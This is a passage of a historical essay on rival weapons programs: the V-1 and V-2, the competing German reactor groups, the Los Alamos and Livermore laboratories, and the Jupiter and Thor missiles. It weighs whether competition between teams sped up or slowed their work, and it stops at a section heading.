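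Estimates of unit costs vary, partly because forced labor kept the price down, but in all of them the V-1 is far cheaper than the Army's V-2. These figures exclude development costs. Neufeld puts total German investment in the V-2 at around two billion marks, or more than 600,000 marks for each missile launched.

The V-1 was ready about two years after the Luftwaffe began it, while the V-2 took eight. But by the end of August 1944 British guns and fighters were destroying most of the V-1s that approached London, whereas nothing could intercept a V-2 in flight. The V-1 killed about 6,000 people in Britain and the V-2 about 2,700, but neither changed the course of the war.

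The V-1 is the best German evidence that a second service can find a cheaper solution. The Army's artillery officers had spent years on a ballistic missile and were unlikely to abandon it for a small airplane. But the Luftwaffe could have accepted the Argus proposal in 1939, before any quarrel with the Army, and by 1942 its bomber losses over Britain had given it another reason to want a pilotless weapon. Rivalry probably helped revive the idea, though nobody can say how long that would have taken otherwise.

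Neufeld also thinks historians have exaggerated the conflict. The two services' development staffs worked together, and in September 1942 Göring approved a joint antiaircraft missile. The V-1 sometimes worried Dornberger, but it never seriously threatened to replace the V-2, and Neufeld does not credit it with speeding up the rocket's development.

### The SS takes over the rocket

Dornberger helped bring the SS into the program. Heinrich Himmler, its leader, first visited Peenemünde in December 1942, and over the next two months Dornberger twice tried to use Himmler's influence to get another meeting with Hitler. Von Braun was already an SS officer. In an interview published by the National WWII Museum, a historian says that Himmler pressed von Braun to join in 1940, when the rocket had little support, and that Dornberger advised him not to cause trouble by refusing.

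Himmler soon began to use this foothold. In 1943 he exploited an unsupported accusation of anti-Nazi activity against the Army commander at Peenemünde, who temporarily lost his post. The SS could also supply prisoners to the program, which was short of workers. According to Neufeld, Dornberger and the factory's managers willingly adopted a proposal to use concentration camp labor, and the SS set up a small camp in one of the factory buildings that June.

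British bombers attacked Peenemünde on the night of August 17, 1943. Production then moved to the Mittelwerk, an underground factory run by Speer's ministry and the SS, where thousands of prisoners died. Popular Science's *Was The V-2 A Nazi Weapon?* describes how Dornberger was losing control by August 20, when Hitler made Himmler interior minister. After the July 1944 attempt on Hitler's life, Himmler also took command of the Army's home forces, including its weapons office, and put SS general Hans Kammler in charge of firing the V-2.

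The SS, which had no competing rocket, acquired the Army's by offering labor and political protection, so its victory is not evidence of which weapon was better. The takeover also came too late to explain much of the delay, because the engineers had already settled the basic design.

### Two reactor designs, one supply of uranium

Germany's uranium work began as two programs by accident. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, traces them to two letters that scientists wrote to the authorities in April 1939. One reached Abraham Esau, a physicist who headed the national bureau of standards. The other reached the Army, which gave the matter to Kurt Diebner, its nuclear physics expert. When war broke out, the Army ordered Esau's bureau to stop its uranium work and took its uranium oxide. It also took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin and put Diebner in charge, with the Nobel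 laureate Werner Heisenberg as an adviser.

Both men wanted a reactor, which can produce plutonium for a bomb as well as energy. A reactor that uses natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons, but very pure graphite and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, work. The Germans chose heavy water, and their only large source was a plant in Norway.

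Reed blames that choice on Walther Bothe, who wrongly concluded in January 1941 that graphite was unsuitable. But according to Walker's *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (2005), another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, showed that Bothe had not allowed properly for impurities, and the Army thought Hanle was probably right but judged that purifying graphite would cost too much. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) adds that a 1940 calculation by the physicist Karl-Heinz Höcker had already favored heavy water, because carbon gave a tenth of the neutron multiplication for the same mass of uranium. If Walker is right, the program's most important technical decision owed more to cost than to rivalry or Bothe's mistake.

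In early 1942 the Army gave up control of the project. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which had never considered Diebner distinguished enough to run its institute, replaced him with Heisenberg. Diebner gathered a group of young physicists at the Army's test site in Gottow, near Berlin. Heisenberg's teams worked with layers of uranium and moderator, which made the calculations easier. Diebner's group placed cubes of uranium in a three-dimensional lattice, so that neutrons leaving a cube in any direction entered the moderator.

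| Experiment | Leader | Layout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-IV, Leipzig, 1942 | Heisenberg | Spherical layers of uranium metal and heavy water | First net gain in neutrons, 13% |
| G-I, Gottow, 1942 | Diebner | Uranium oxide in cube-shaped holes in paraffin | First trial of the lattice, with improvised materials |
| G-II and G-III, Gottow, 1943 | Diebner | Metal cubes in frozen, then liquid, heavy water | Far better than earlier Leipzig and Berlin experiments |
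| B-VI and B-VII, Berlin, 1944 | Heisenberg | Metal plates in heavy water | Gain in neutrons, but a weaker layout than Gottow's |
| B-VIII, Haigerloch, 1945 | Heisenberg | 664 metal cubes in heavy water | Nearly sevenfold multiplication, no self-sustaining reaction |

*An Early History of Heavy Water* reports that L-IV was the first pile of uranium and heavy water to produce more neutrons than the experimenters put in. Diebner's team then made faster progress using whatever materials it could find, spooning uranium oxide powder into the paraffin by hand for its G-I experiment. Heisenberg meanwhile waited for large metal plates that the manufacturer had trouble casting.

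Höcker evaluated the Gottow work and found the lattice much better than the layers, although he thought rods would be better than either. Esau, who was back in charge of nuclear research, agreed in the summer of 1943. He had also transferred heavy water from Heisenberg's institute to Diebner. But Heisenberg had the support of Albert Vögler, the industrialist who headed the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, and together they persuaded Speer to replace Esau. Esau's successor, Walther Gerlach, supported both groups.

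Heisenberg's institute continued to use plates. In April 1944 he told Vögler that its latest experiments had multiplied neutrons more than any earlier ones. Walker judges that they did not match the Gottow results. Both may be right, because a bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface and so can multiply them more even with a worse layout. To tell Vögler which design was better, a physicist would have had to compare them at the same size. Heisenberg's team eventually planned to use rods, but the war made them impossible to obtain. For its last experiment, in a cave at Haigerloch in southern Germany, the team copied Diebner's cubes without giving him proper credit.

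*New Neutronics Analysis of Heisenberg's B-VIII Reactor* (2022) reports that the fuel was divided in 1944 into 664 cubes for Heisenberg and 470 for Diebner, about 60 and 40 percent. Other counts put the number outside Haigerloch at around 400. According to a Courthouse News report on research by Timothy Koeth and Miriam Hiebert, the 664 cubes were too few for a self-sustaining reaction. Koeth and Hiebert thought a pooled effort might have produced a working reactor.

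But the cubes alone would probably not have been enough. In 1947 Heisenberg estimated that the Haigerloch reactor, which held about 1,300 liters of heavy water, had needed only a little more uranium but nearly 50 percent more heavy water. Combining the groups' cubes would have met the uranium shortage but not the larger shortage of heavy water. An experimental reactor in 1945 also could not have produced enough plutonium for a bomb before Germany surrendered.

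Walker also accepts the historian Rainer Karlsch's claim that in the last months of the war Diebner's group tested what it believed was a nuclear weapon, without telling Heisenberg. Walker leaves open whether the device produced any nuclear reactions. Physicists who later analyzed soil from the supposed test site found no evidence of a nuclear explosion.

### Did rivalry cripple German weapons work?

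The uranium project is the strongest case of rivalry slowing a German weapons program. Koeth and Hiebert's 2019 article in Physics Today lists "fierce competition over finite resources," personal rivalries and poor management among the reasons for its slow progress. Two groups in the project were competing for uranium metal and heavy water, which more money could not have supplied quickly.

Scale mattered more, however. In November 1941 Heisenberg thought that a reactor would need 5 to 10 tons of uranium metal and the same amount of heavy water. Physics Today's *A note on German uranium stores* calculates that all the known cubes weighed about 2.5 tons. The first American reactor, which reached a chain reaction in December 1942, contained 5.6 tons of uranium metal and 37 tons of oxide. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a graphite reactor needs more uranium than a heavy-water one,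 but the American plutonium reactors that followed held up to 255 tons each.

The Army had already decided not to attempt anything on that scale. In the winter of 1941–42, with the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled, it concluded that nuclear weapons would not decide the war for either side. Walker considers this a reasonable judgment. After that, heavy water was in short supply, as it would have been for a single German team. The Norwegian plant never delivered as much as the Germans expected, partly because its owner gave priority to other products, and Allied sabotage and bombing interrupted production. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry that carried the last shipment.

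Diebner's competing group also produced the better layout. The evidence was available by mid-1943, but the program lost that advantage because nobody could make Heisenberg's institute act on it. The Germans funded the kind of cheap early tests that Nelson later recommended, but the official who tried to act on the results lost his job.

Rivalry explains even less of the delay to the missiles. The August 1943 raid, the move underground and the shortage of ground equipment all held up the V-2. Schmundt-Thomas (2026), in *Bottleneck*, argues that historians have overlooked the supply of liquid oxygen, which evaporates if the launch crews do not use it promptly. Building and protecting that supply became the main operational concern of the program's military leaders. The V-1 did not need liquid oxygen, so the two missiles did not compete for it the way the two reactor groups competed for heavy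 water.

Schaarschmidt's (2017) more general work on the Nazi state, *Multi-Level Governance in Hitler's Germany*, also gives reason to doubt that polycracy made the regime ineffective. It sets out to explain the regime's "fatal efficiency and relative stability". The weapons programs suggest a narrower fault, which is that Germany could mobilize people and materials for a project quickly but was bad at stopping one. The Army's rocket cost about two billion marks, and the commission that compared it with a much cheaper weapon left both programs running.

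## Los Alamos and Livermore

Since 1952 the United States has paid two laboratories to design nuclear warheads. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The newer laboratory, Livermore, in California, soon became its competitor. In the early decades both answered to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear program, and the University of California managed both. Nuclear tests showed everyone whether a design worked, so the two laboratories had to accept the results, whereas Germany's rocket and reactor teams seldom faced a judgment they had to accept.

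### How the second laboratory came about

The founding of Livermore is often told as a quarrel between two physicists, Edward Teller and Robert Oppenheimer. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Teller campaigned for a hydrogen bomb, which draws much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be far more powerful than a bomb that only splits heavy ones. Teller and his Air Force allies wanted a new laboratory to build it. Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war and now advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), opposed them. The AEC also opposed them at first because it wanted to protect Los Alamos.

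Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, calls this account partisan and incomplete, though not exactly wrong. He was Livermore's own historian and worked from archives. He gives much of the credit to Ernest Lawrence, head of the University of California's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, and to Herbert York, Lawrence's former student.

Lawrence also wanted a hydrogen bomb, and proposed a giant particle accelerator to make tritium, a rare heavy form of hydrogen, for its fuel. The machine could also make plutonium. The prototype's vacuum chamber was sixty feet long and sixty feet across, too big for Berkeley, so the AEC took over an abandoned naval air station at Livermore, forty miles away. A subsidiary of Standard Oil began construction in June 1950. The machine never ran without problems. Prospectors then found large uranium deposits on the Colorado Plateau,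 in the American Southwest, which removed much of the reason for building it, and the AEC ended the program in August 1952. The agency still had a large, convenient site at Livermore, and Lawrence, a famous physicist, was associated with it.

York provided the staff. In February 1950 he and a colleague, Hugh Bradner, flew to Los Alamos to ask how Berkeley could help with the hydrogen bomb. They agreed to measure the temperature of burning fusion fuel in a 1951 test called George, and they set up and checked the equipment at Livermore. The experiment succeeded. Oppenheimer and Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, both later testified that these young physicists and the existing facility had helped change their minds about a second laboratory.

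In December 1951, AEC commissioner Thomas Murray approached Lawrence about a laboratory near Berkeley. Teller visited Livermore in February. He had hoped for something more ambitious but was willing to leave the University of Chicago for it. York later observed that a branch of an existing laboratory, on an existing site, was much easier to approve than a new institution "somewhere". The Livermore laboratory opened on September 2, 1952, with 123 employees, about fifty of them still in Berkeley, and a projected budget of $600,000.

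The AEC had asked the university for instruments and component tests to support the hydrogen bomb program, and had not announced a contest. York's first plan assumed that Livermore would mainly run diagnostic experiments for Los Alamos. The National Academies, by contrast, say the government founded Livermore to compete and chartered it to pursue deliberately different designs. Teller and his allies wanted such a competitor, and Livermore became one within a few years. Hacker found that neither the university nor the AEC worried much about formal mission statements, so Livermore's staff had much freedom to turn a supporting role into a rivalry.

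### Did the rivalry hasten the hydrogen bomb?

Competition between the two laboratories did not speed up the first American hydrogen bomb, although Washington Monthly reports a common view among historians that it gave the United States the weapon sooner. Los Alamos had designed the first device, called Mike, before Livermore opened, and exploded it two months after the opening, on November 1, 1952. Newspapers at the time credited Livermore with the test, which infuriated Los Alamos and probably helped the mistaken view survive.

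The physicists who later founded Livermore had contributed earlier, but only by helping Los Alamos with the George measurement. Their help mattered less than they expected, because the theory behind the George device no longer applied. In March 1951, two months before the test, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found a better way to build a hydrogen bomb, using radiation from a fission explosion to compress the fusion fuel.

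A more serious form of the claim is that the United States would have had the hydrogen bomb earlier if Los Alamos had faced a rival in the 1940s. Enrico Fermi had suggested a fusion weapon about ten years before Mike. For most of that time Los Alamos concentrated on a design known as the Super, in which a fission bomb would ignite one end of a cylinder of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the burning would spread along it. Determining whether this would work required calculations that the computers of the day could not complete. The laboratory had also lost much of its staff after the war and had too little housing for replacements. The military had not asked for such a weapon, and improving fission bombs came first.

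In 1950 Ulam and others did part of the ignition calculation for the Super by hand, and a simulation on the early computer ENIAC followed. The Super turned out to need far more tritium to ignite than its supporters had hoped, and the AEC had no reactors designed to make tritium in quantity. A second laboratory would have needed the same tritium and computing time and recruited from the same small group of physicists, which would have limited what it could add.

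A rival laboratory might still have looked beyond the Super sooner. Soviet physicists developed their hydrogen bomb without high-speed computers, so the shortage of computing did not block every design. But the most likely leader of a rival laboratory in the 1940s was Teller, the Super's main advocate, and two laboratories could easily have spent those years on the same failing idea. It is also unclear that the program was slow, since less than three years passed between President Truman's January 1950 decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb and the Mike test.

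Los Alamos faced the prospect of a competitor before Livermore existed. Teller was lobbying for a second laboratory by the spring of 1951, while Los Alamos was starting to turn the new design into a device. Zupo (2025) notes in *Eternal Hunger* that Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, saw the proposed laboratory as a threat to his resources. The threat may have made his staff work faster, but a presidential decision, the war in Korea, a Soviet atomic bomb and a design that finally looked workable already gave them strong reasons to hurry. Bradbury had also put a leader in charge of the test program in the autumn of 1951, before Murray approached Lawrence. Neither Hacker nor Washington Monthly identifies a date that Los Alamos moved forward because of the threat, which a historian would need to credit it with an earlier bomb.

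### Failure and growth

Livermore's novice designers tried ideas that Los Alamos had passed over, and the first ones worked poorly. Their first test, in Nevada in March 1953, released so little energy that it did not knock down the 300-foot tower holding the device. According to Zupo, Livermore then received a framed photograph of the tower with a note asking it to leave future towers intact so that Los Alamos could reuse them. Livermore's other early tests, including one at Bikini in the Pacific in 1954, also released far less energy than the designers had predicted.

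These failures led to calls for the laboratory's closure, but its budget kept growing. Hacker and Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998) give the figures below. The budgets include non-weapons work and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Staff | Annual budget | Weapons work by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 123 | $0.6 million | None |
| 1954 | Over 1,000 | $14 million | Failed tests in Nevada and at Bikini |
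| 1958 | 3,000 | $55 million | Successful tests from 1955, Polaris warhead in development |
| 1961 | About 4,000 | $78 million | Polaris warhead at sea |
| 1971 | 5,300 | $129 million | Most of the strategic warheads in the stockpile |
| 1988 | 8,200 | $896 million | Warhead for the MX missile, research on x-ray lasers |

If the AEC had judged the laboratories on their first few tests, it would have closed Livermore in 1954. Instead, Livermore's designers had time to learn, and their fission designs began to work in the spring of 1955. That year they received their first assignment, the warhead for the Navy's Regulus II missile. The Navy cancelled the missile, but the warhead design went into a bomb for carrier aircraft. Continued funding is not always a sign of good judgment, as Germany also kept paying for teams that had disappointed it. In Livermore's case, it gave the United States a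 new group of experienced designers.

### A small warhead for Polaris

In the summer of 1956 the Navy invited people from both laboratories to a study of submarine warfare. Bartman (2023), in *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*, an article for a magazine that Los Alamos publishes, describes how Teller startled the meeting by declaring that Livermore could build a one-megaton warhead for a submarine's missile within five years. The warhead would have to be less than a tenth the size of any existing weapon of that power. Carson Mark, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, thought half a megaton was more realistic.

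The Navy had planned to put a much larger missile to sea, but a light warhead made a smaller one practical. In June 1957 the Navy assigned Livermore to develop the warhead for the new missile, Polaris. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite that October, the Navy moved up its target date for deploying Polaris. It accepted the first sixteen warheads, called the W47, in July 1960. The submarine *George Washington* left on patrol with them four months later, ahead of the most optimistic schedule, according to another article in Science & Technology Review. Most later American strategic warheads had small, light designs descended from the W47.

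The W47 is the best evidence that the rivalry sped anything up. Livermore, which needed work, made a bold offer to the Navy, which needed a warhead, and delivered it in four years. But the first version yielded about 600 kilotons, closer to Mark's half megaton than to Teller's promise. A version of more than a megaton followed in about 1962. If Los Alamos had won the job and kept to Mark's estimate, the Navy might have had a similar weapon at a similar time. Teller's offer probably persuaded the Navy that the smaller missile was worth building, and much of the urgency then came from Sputnik.

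In 1958 Livermore also found that the W47's fission trigger might produce a nuclear explosion if the surrounding high explosive accidentally went off at a single point. The United States stopped testing that November, under a moratorium that lasted until September 1961, so the laboratory could not prove a safer trigger. Instead, it put a wire of neutron-absorbing material inside the trigger that a motor pulled out as the warhead armed. The wires became brittle in storage, and some could break or jam, which would have made the warhead a dud. By the mid-1960s this may have affected more than half of the W47s of one type, and the AEC had to rebuild them.

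On May 6, 1962, a submerged Navy submarine fired a Polaris missile whose warhead exploded over the ocean a thousand miles away. This was the only test of an American nuclear missile from launch to detonation. One success could show that the design was sound, but not how many warheads would fail after a few years in a submarine.

Livermore and Los Alamos both modified weapons that they could not test and trusted their calculations. The moratorium and the hurry to deploy explain this better than a difference in character between the laboratories. Los Alamos changed the explosive in its W52, an Army missile warhead, while testing was suspended, and the warhead failed when the AEC tested it in 1963. Rivalry may still have encouraged Livermore's risk. Livermore had staked its reputation on the Polaris date, and a laboratory with less to prove might have asked the Navy to wait for a trigger that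 needed no wire.

Members of Congress were still arguing about such faults decades later. According to the *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, six of them asked Livermore's director to let Ray Kidder, a physicist at the laboratory, study whether past problems proved that the country needed nuclear tests to keep its warheads reliable.

### The duty to be different

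Los Alamos and Livermore had almost the same mission but behaved very differently. *Warhead politics* (Francis, 1995), an MIT doctoral thesis in political science, seeks the explanation in their joint history. It names four influences on what each laboratory did: how many nuclear weapons the military wanted, an informal rule that the laboratories should not duplicate each other, congressional support for competition, and Livermore's position as the "second lab".

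The rule against duplication constrained Livermore more than Los Alamos. Los Alamos already had the proven designs and the best connections with the Air Force, which then received most of the weapons. If Livermore had offered a slightly better version of a Los Alamos warhead, critics could have asked why the country needed two laboratories. Los Alamos could keep improving its existing designs, but Livermore had to offer something Los Alamos was not making, which usually meant something smaller, stranger or less certain to work. Much of Livermore's boldness therefore came from its position as the second laboratory, though Teller's personality may also have contributed.

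Dasgupta and Maskin described how competing teams tend to choose similar approaches. An informal rule against copying counters that tendency, but it can go too far if it forces the newcomer to choose an approach because it is different rather than promising. Livermore's first failed tests look like examples of that.

Francis made stronger claims in an interview with Markoff (2011) for *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race*. Francis said that competition between the laboratories drove innovation in the arms race as much as competition with the Soviet Union did, or even more, and that it was essential to the emergence of intercontinental missiles, which needed lighter and more powerful warheads.

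Livermore's influence is much clearer in Polaris and the lighter land-based missiles of the 1960s than in Atlas, the Air Force's first intercontinental missile. The Air Force gave Atlas urgent priority in 1954, after Los Alamos had tested lighter hydrogen bombs and before Livermore had produced a successful design. It is also hard to argue that the rivalry between the laboratories mattered more than the rivalry with the Soviet Union, since Congress would hardly have paid for two weapons laboratories without the latter. The two rivalries had a combined influence, and the Soviet government set up its own second weapons laboratory in 1955.

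### Does a laboratory create demand for its weapons?

Zupo sees the same history as a warning. Livermore depended on outside funding, and nuclear weapons work was the surest way to get it, so the laboratory learned to influence policy on how many weapons the country would build. Zupo concludes that the laboratory helps drive arms races, including the present one with Russia and China.

The evidence includes Livermore's Polaris promise, which the laboratory made before working out how to keep it. Zupo also describes how RAND analysts spent long periods at Livermore in the 1950s. One of them, Herman Kahn, had an office there. The analysts argued that smaller warheads would make American forces harder to destroy in a first strike, and Livermore then designed smaller warheads. Teller lobbied against a nuclear test ban while his laboratory depended on testing. In 1978 a scientist who knew both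 laboratories told the Washington Post that the laboratories were "overselling" the effects of their designs in the struggle to be number one.

Zupo's article, published in an undergraduate research journal, contains at least one serious error. Zupo writes that the AEC approved Livermore after a hydrogen bomb test that came out of Teller's work there, but the approval came before the test, and Los Alamos made the bomb. Zupo also compares the 36 percent of Livermore's budget that went to nuclear weapons research and development in 1991 with the 84.3 percent of its 2024 request that was for "nuclear weapons activities". These categories may differ, because the 2024 figure can include maintenance and large experimental facilities.

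The main difficulty is that laboratories do not always get the weapons they want. In the 1950s and 1960s Livermore developed a nuclear ramjet engine for unmanned aircraft. The prototype passed its first tests in 1964, and the Defense Department cancelled the project a week later because it did not need the engine. Plans to dig canals and release natural gas with nuclear explosions were also abandoned. In the 1970s Livermore lost its near-monopoly on intercontinental missile warheads, and the government gave the warhead for the Trident submarine missile to Los Alamos. Having two laboratories made it easier for the government to refuse one of them.

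Even without a rival, a weapons laboratory would also have had its own reasons to warn Congress about Soviet progress and to oppose a test ban. Competition adds a reason to promise more than the other laboratory, as Teller's offer in 1956 and the complaint of 1978 both suggest. The National Academies, which admire the competition, write that smaller warheads opened up "new military options". Zupo objects to much the same result. Whether new options are welcome depends on whether one is a sponsor seeking an advantage over an enemy or someone who would prefer both sides to have fewer.

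### What fifty design competitions required

The two laboratories held more than fifty formal design competitions during the Cold War, by the National Academies' count. The teams engineered, built and tested prototypes, and the production plants then made the designs that the sponsor chose. In the competition for the W88, a submarine missile warhead, the aim was to reach a set yield in the smallest possible package, and both laboratories greatly reduced the size.

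Sandia was the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of a weapon, such as the radar and the firing system. It worked with Los Alamos from its main site in Albuquerque, and in 1956 it opened a branch beside Livermore to work with that laboratory. Staff at the branch took pride in doing things differently but still relied on Albuquerque for many components. The government duplicated the design teams, where a second opinion was most useful, but Los Alamos and Livermore shared one test site in Nevada and one set of production plants.

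The teams also kept fewer secrets from each other than German teams did. When a test had disappointing results, the three laboratories shared them to find the flaw. Los Alamos could learn from a Livermore failure without repeating it, and the sponsor got some of the benefits of cooperation while still having competing designs.

The National Academies' committee concluded that the system had depended on six things: very able staff, two teams with comparable skills and different methods, a habit of internal review in each laboratory, competitions that led to weapons the military fielded, a strong sense of an international threat, and nuclear tests. It relied on its members' experience and on discussions with laboratory experts. Many of these people had spent their careers inside the system, so the list is better evidence of what good competition felt like than of whether each item was necessary.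 The list includes a foreign threat, so by the committee's own account the internal rivalry worked while an external race was going on.

Before 1992 the laboratories reviewed each other's work less often and less formally than they do now, usually after a test had failed. The most famous case was the x-ray laser. In the 1980s Livermore studied a device in which a nuclear explosion would power x-ray beams to destroy missiles in flight. Teller promoted the idea to President Reagan, who in 1983 launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a large missile defense research program. Los Alamos later showed that Livermore's concept was not feasible. Part of the problem was that Livermore's instruments had produced some of the brightness they recorded. Budgets fell from 1989, and Livermore closed its x-ray laser division in 1990.

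This is a strong argument for having a competent rival, because few people outside the two laboratories had the skill and security clearances to check the work. But the check came after the president had made his speech and Congress had spent the money. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons program, had already objected that Teller was exaggerating the results. He was unable to correct the problem, and resigned from that post in 1985.

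A rival laboratory's criticism can also be wrong. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore reviewed the W88, which Los Alamos had designed, and advised the government not to build it, calling it unsafe. Washington Monthly reports that this judgment was mistaken and that Los Alamos took it as an insult. But the same article quotes the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied both laboratories, as saying that an outsider who wants to know what is wrong with a project at one should ask the other. Each laboratory's criticism of its competitor is informed but self-interested, so the government needs some expertise of its own to weigh it.

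### Peer review after the end of testing

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, after more than a thousand tests. The laboratories then had no new warheads to compete for and could no longer settle their arguments by testing. Martz (2014) adds that designers could no longer keep up their skills by designing and producing new weapons. With the Cold War over, many people also thought the country no longer needed two design laboratories.

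The government founded Livermore as a second laboratory to produce more and different weapons, but later kept it partly to find mistakes in existing ones. In September 1995, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary explained that the Defense Department was not comfortable ending tests without an independent check on Los Alamos, the American Institute of Physics reported at the time.

Each year, teams from each laboratory now review problems with the other's warheads, and their findings inform the annual assessment of the weapons. The laboratories use some of the same machines. Bartman reports that Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia shared time equally on Livermore's Sierra supercomputer. But Los Alamos and Livermore write separate computer codes to simulate nuclear explosions so that they can compare the results.

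Because the two laboratories use separate codes, a programming mistake or a bad approximation is less likely to go unnoticed. Separate codes give less protection against a mistaken assumption that both laboratories share. Both codes rely on data from the old tests, and if those data are a poor guide to how a forty-year-old part behaves, both may give the same wrong answer. Experiments that compress plutonium without starting a chain reaction help reduce this risk.

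The laboratories also kept competing for money. In 2005 Slate's *A Nuclear Family Rivalry* described how senators had tried to end funding for Livermore's National Ignition Facility, a giant laser that recreates some of the conditions in a nuclear explosion. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, Los Alamos's main supporter in Congress, complained that the laser was taking resources from other important research. Each laboratory had senators on its side, and a nuclear test could not settle a dispute over budgets.

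Formal design competition returned briefly with the Reliable Replacement Warhead. The government asked each laboratory to design a warhead that would be safer and easier to maintain than the old ones and would not need a nuclear test. In March 2007 it chose Livermore's design, which drew on one the laboratory had tested before 1992. Los Alamos had proposed a newer combination of components.

Livermore, the bolder laboratory in the 1950s, won with the safer proposal. This supports Francis's view that the sponsor's demands shape the laboratories' strategies, because a customer that cannot test a weapon will value evidence more than originality. World Politics Review's *Administration Moves Forward With Controversial New Nuclear Warhead* reports that Livermore's team also intended to adopt the best features of the Los Alamos proposal, so the contest did not waste all of the losing team's work.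 But Congress refused to fund the next stage, and the program ended without producing a warhead.

The government now gives each laboratory its own weapons to look after. Bartman counted seven types in the stockpile in 2023, three under Livermore and four under Los Alamos. Los Alamos is also developing the W93, a new submarine warhead. Livermore is working on the W87-1, which will replace a Los Alamos warhead on land-based missiles and is due to enter production in 2030. It will be the first warhead since the Cold War made entirely of new parts.

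Livermore cannot build its W87-1 warhead without Los Alamos, which supplies the detonators and plutonium cores and reviews the design. Livermore also uses a Los Alamos x-ray machine to photograph test implosions. A delay at Los Alamos would therefore hold up its competitor's warhead, and the people best placed to find a flaw in the design are employed by the laboratory that makes the warhead's most important part.

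## The Army's Jupiter and the Air Force's Thor

From late 1955, the US Army developed Jupiter and the US Air Force developed Thor, both missiles that could carry a hydrogen bomb about 1,500 miles. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, approved both projects, took a year to rule on which service would operate the missiles, and left office in 1957 without choosing between Jupiter and Thor. The government manufactured both, although it normally put only one design into production when Los Alamos and Livermore competed for a warhead.

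### Why two services could claim the same missile

The Army saw missiles as long-range artillery shells, while the Air Force saw them as aircraft without pilots. Jacob Neufeld (1990), an Air Force historian (not the Neufeld who studied the V-2), describes a board that tried to settle the dispute in January 1950. The services agreed only to share their test ranges and revive a joint committee on requirements. The Air Force also proposed that each service develop only one missile in each category it was responsible for. That would have cut the national program to thirteen projects, but the other services did not accept the proposal.

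In March 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote their own agreement, which gave the Army missiles that would supplement or extend its artillery but set no maximum range. Deveraux (2021) points out in *Whose Role Is It Anyway?* that the Army then set a requirement for ranges of up to 750 miles, more than 30 times the range of its guns. A new agreement in November 1954 allowed the Army to develop missiles for "tactical targets" in its zone of combat operations, but the chiefs defined neither the targets nor the zone. Deveraux, an Army major, thinks this was predictable because no service chief wanted to sign away a new technology, so they could agree only on wording that each could interpret in his own way.

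The demand for a 1,500-mile missile came from outside the armed services. In February 1955 a panel of scientists under James Killian warned President Eisenhower about the risk of a Soviet surprise attack. It recommended giving the highest priority to an intercontinental missile, but also building a shorter-range missile because that could be ready sooner. The panel suggested land- and ship-launched versions of the shorter-range missile.

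The Army already had a team that could build an intermediate-range missile. Wernher von Braun's group, which had developed the V-2 for Germany, now worked at the Army's Redstone Arsenal in Alabama and had flown a shorter-range missile, the Redstone. In June 1955 von Braun proposed a 1,000-mile missile to the Defense Department, and in July he offered one with the 1,500-mile range the department now wanted. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff until that June, had preferred to extend the Redstone's range to 500 miles, which would have been less likely to provoke the Air Force.

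None of the five options the department was considering that summer came from the Army. The Air Force suggested dividing von Braun's engineers among the services. The Secretary of the Army refused, and in September von Braun made the case to Wilson in person. The Army seems to have wanted the missile mainly because it had von Braun's team. In April 1956 Ridgway's successor, General Maxwell Taylor, told Eisenhower that the Army was developing Jupiter to take advantage of its Redstone experience and had no clear proposals for using it.

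The Navy's need for a ship-based missile gave the project a better justification. In November 1955 Wilson assigned one missile to the Air Force and a second to the Army and Navy jointly. The second was to be both a ship-based missile and a land-based alternative to the first. Eisenhower approved the plan in December with "some qualms", because he suspected the services had spent the autumn arguing over who would get the work.

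### The Navy joins and leaves

The Navy's requirements made Jupiter harder to design. According to *Findings Resulting From Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960), by Congress's auditors at GAO, the missile needed a stronger tail, a faster takeoff to avoid hitting the ship, and guidance that worked from a moving launcher. The Army's engineers spent much of 1956 on problems with navigation and ships, according to *Jupiter SM-78 Weapon System*, a website that reproduces an Army history. Even so, by September they expected to launch the first Jupiter three months ahead of schedule.

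But the Navy disliked liquid fuel, which is dangerous to store and handle on a ship, and wanted a shorter missile. In the summer of 1956 it became clear that warheads would soon be much lighter, partly because of Livermore's promise. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting* includes a later official explanation that a missile four-tenths the size of Jupiter could now do the job. Solid fuel was also improving, and the Navy left in December 1956 to develop Polaris. By then the Army could not change Jupiter much, so its land missile kept a basic design shaped partly by the needs of ships.

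The Army lost its partner just after Wilson had taken away its right to use the missile.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1955 | Wilson approves Thor and Jupiter |
| November 26, 1956 | Wilson gives the Air Force sole control of land-based missiles of this range |
| December 1956 | The Navy leaves the Jupiter program |
| January 25, 1957 | The first Thor explodes on its launch stand |
| March 1, 1957 | The first Jupiter explodes in flight |
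| May 1957 | First successful Jupiter flight |
| August 1957 | Wilson tells a committee to merge the two missiles |
| September 1957 | First successful Thor flight |
| October 4, 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik |
| Late 1957 | Wilson's successor, Neil McElroy, orders both missiles into production |

Spaceline's *Jupiter Fact Sheet* dates the first Jupiter flight to April 26, 1957, but other chronologies count the March failure as the first.

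### The ruling of November 1956

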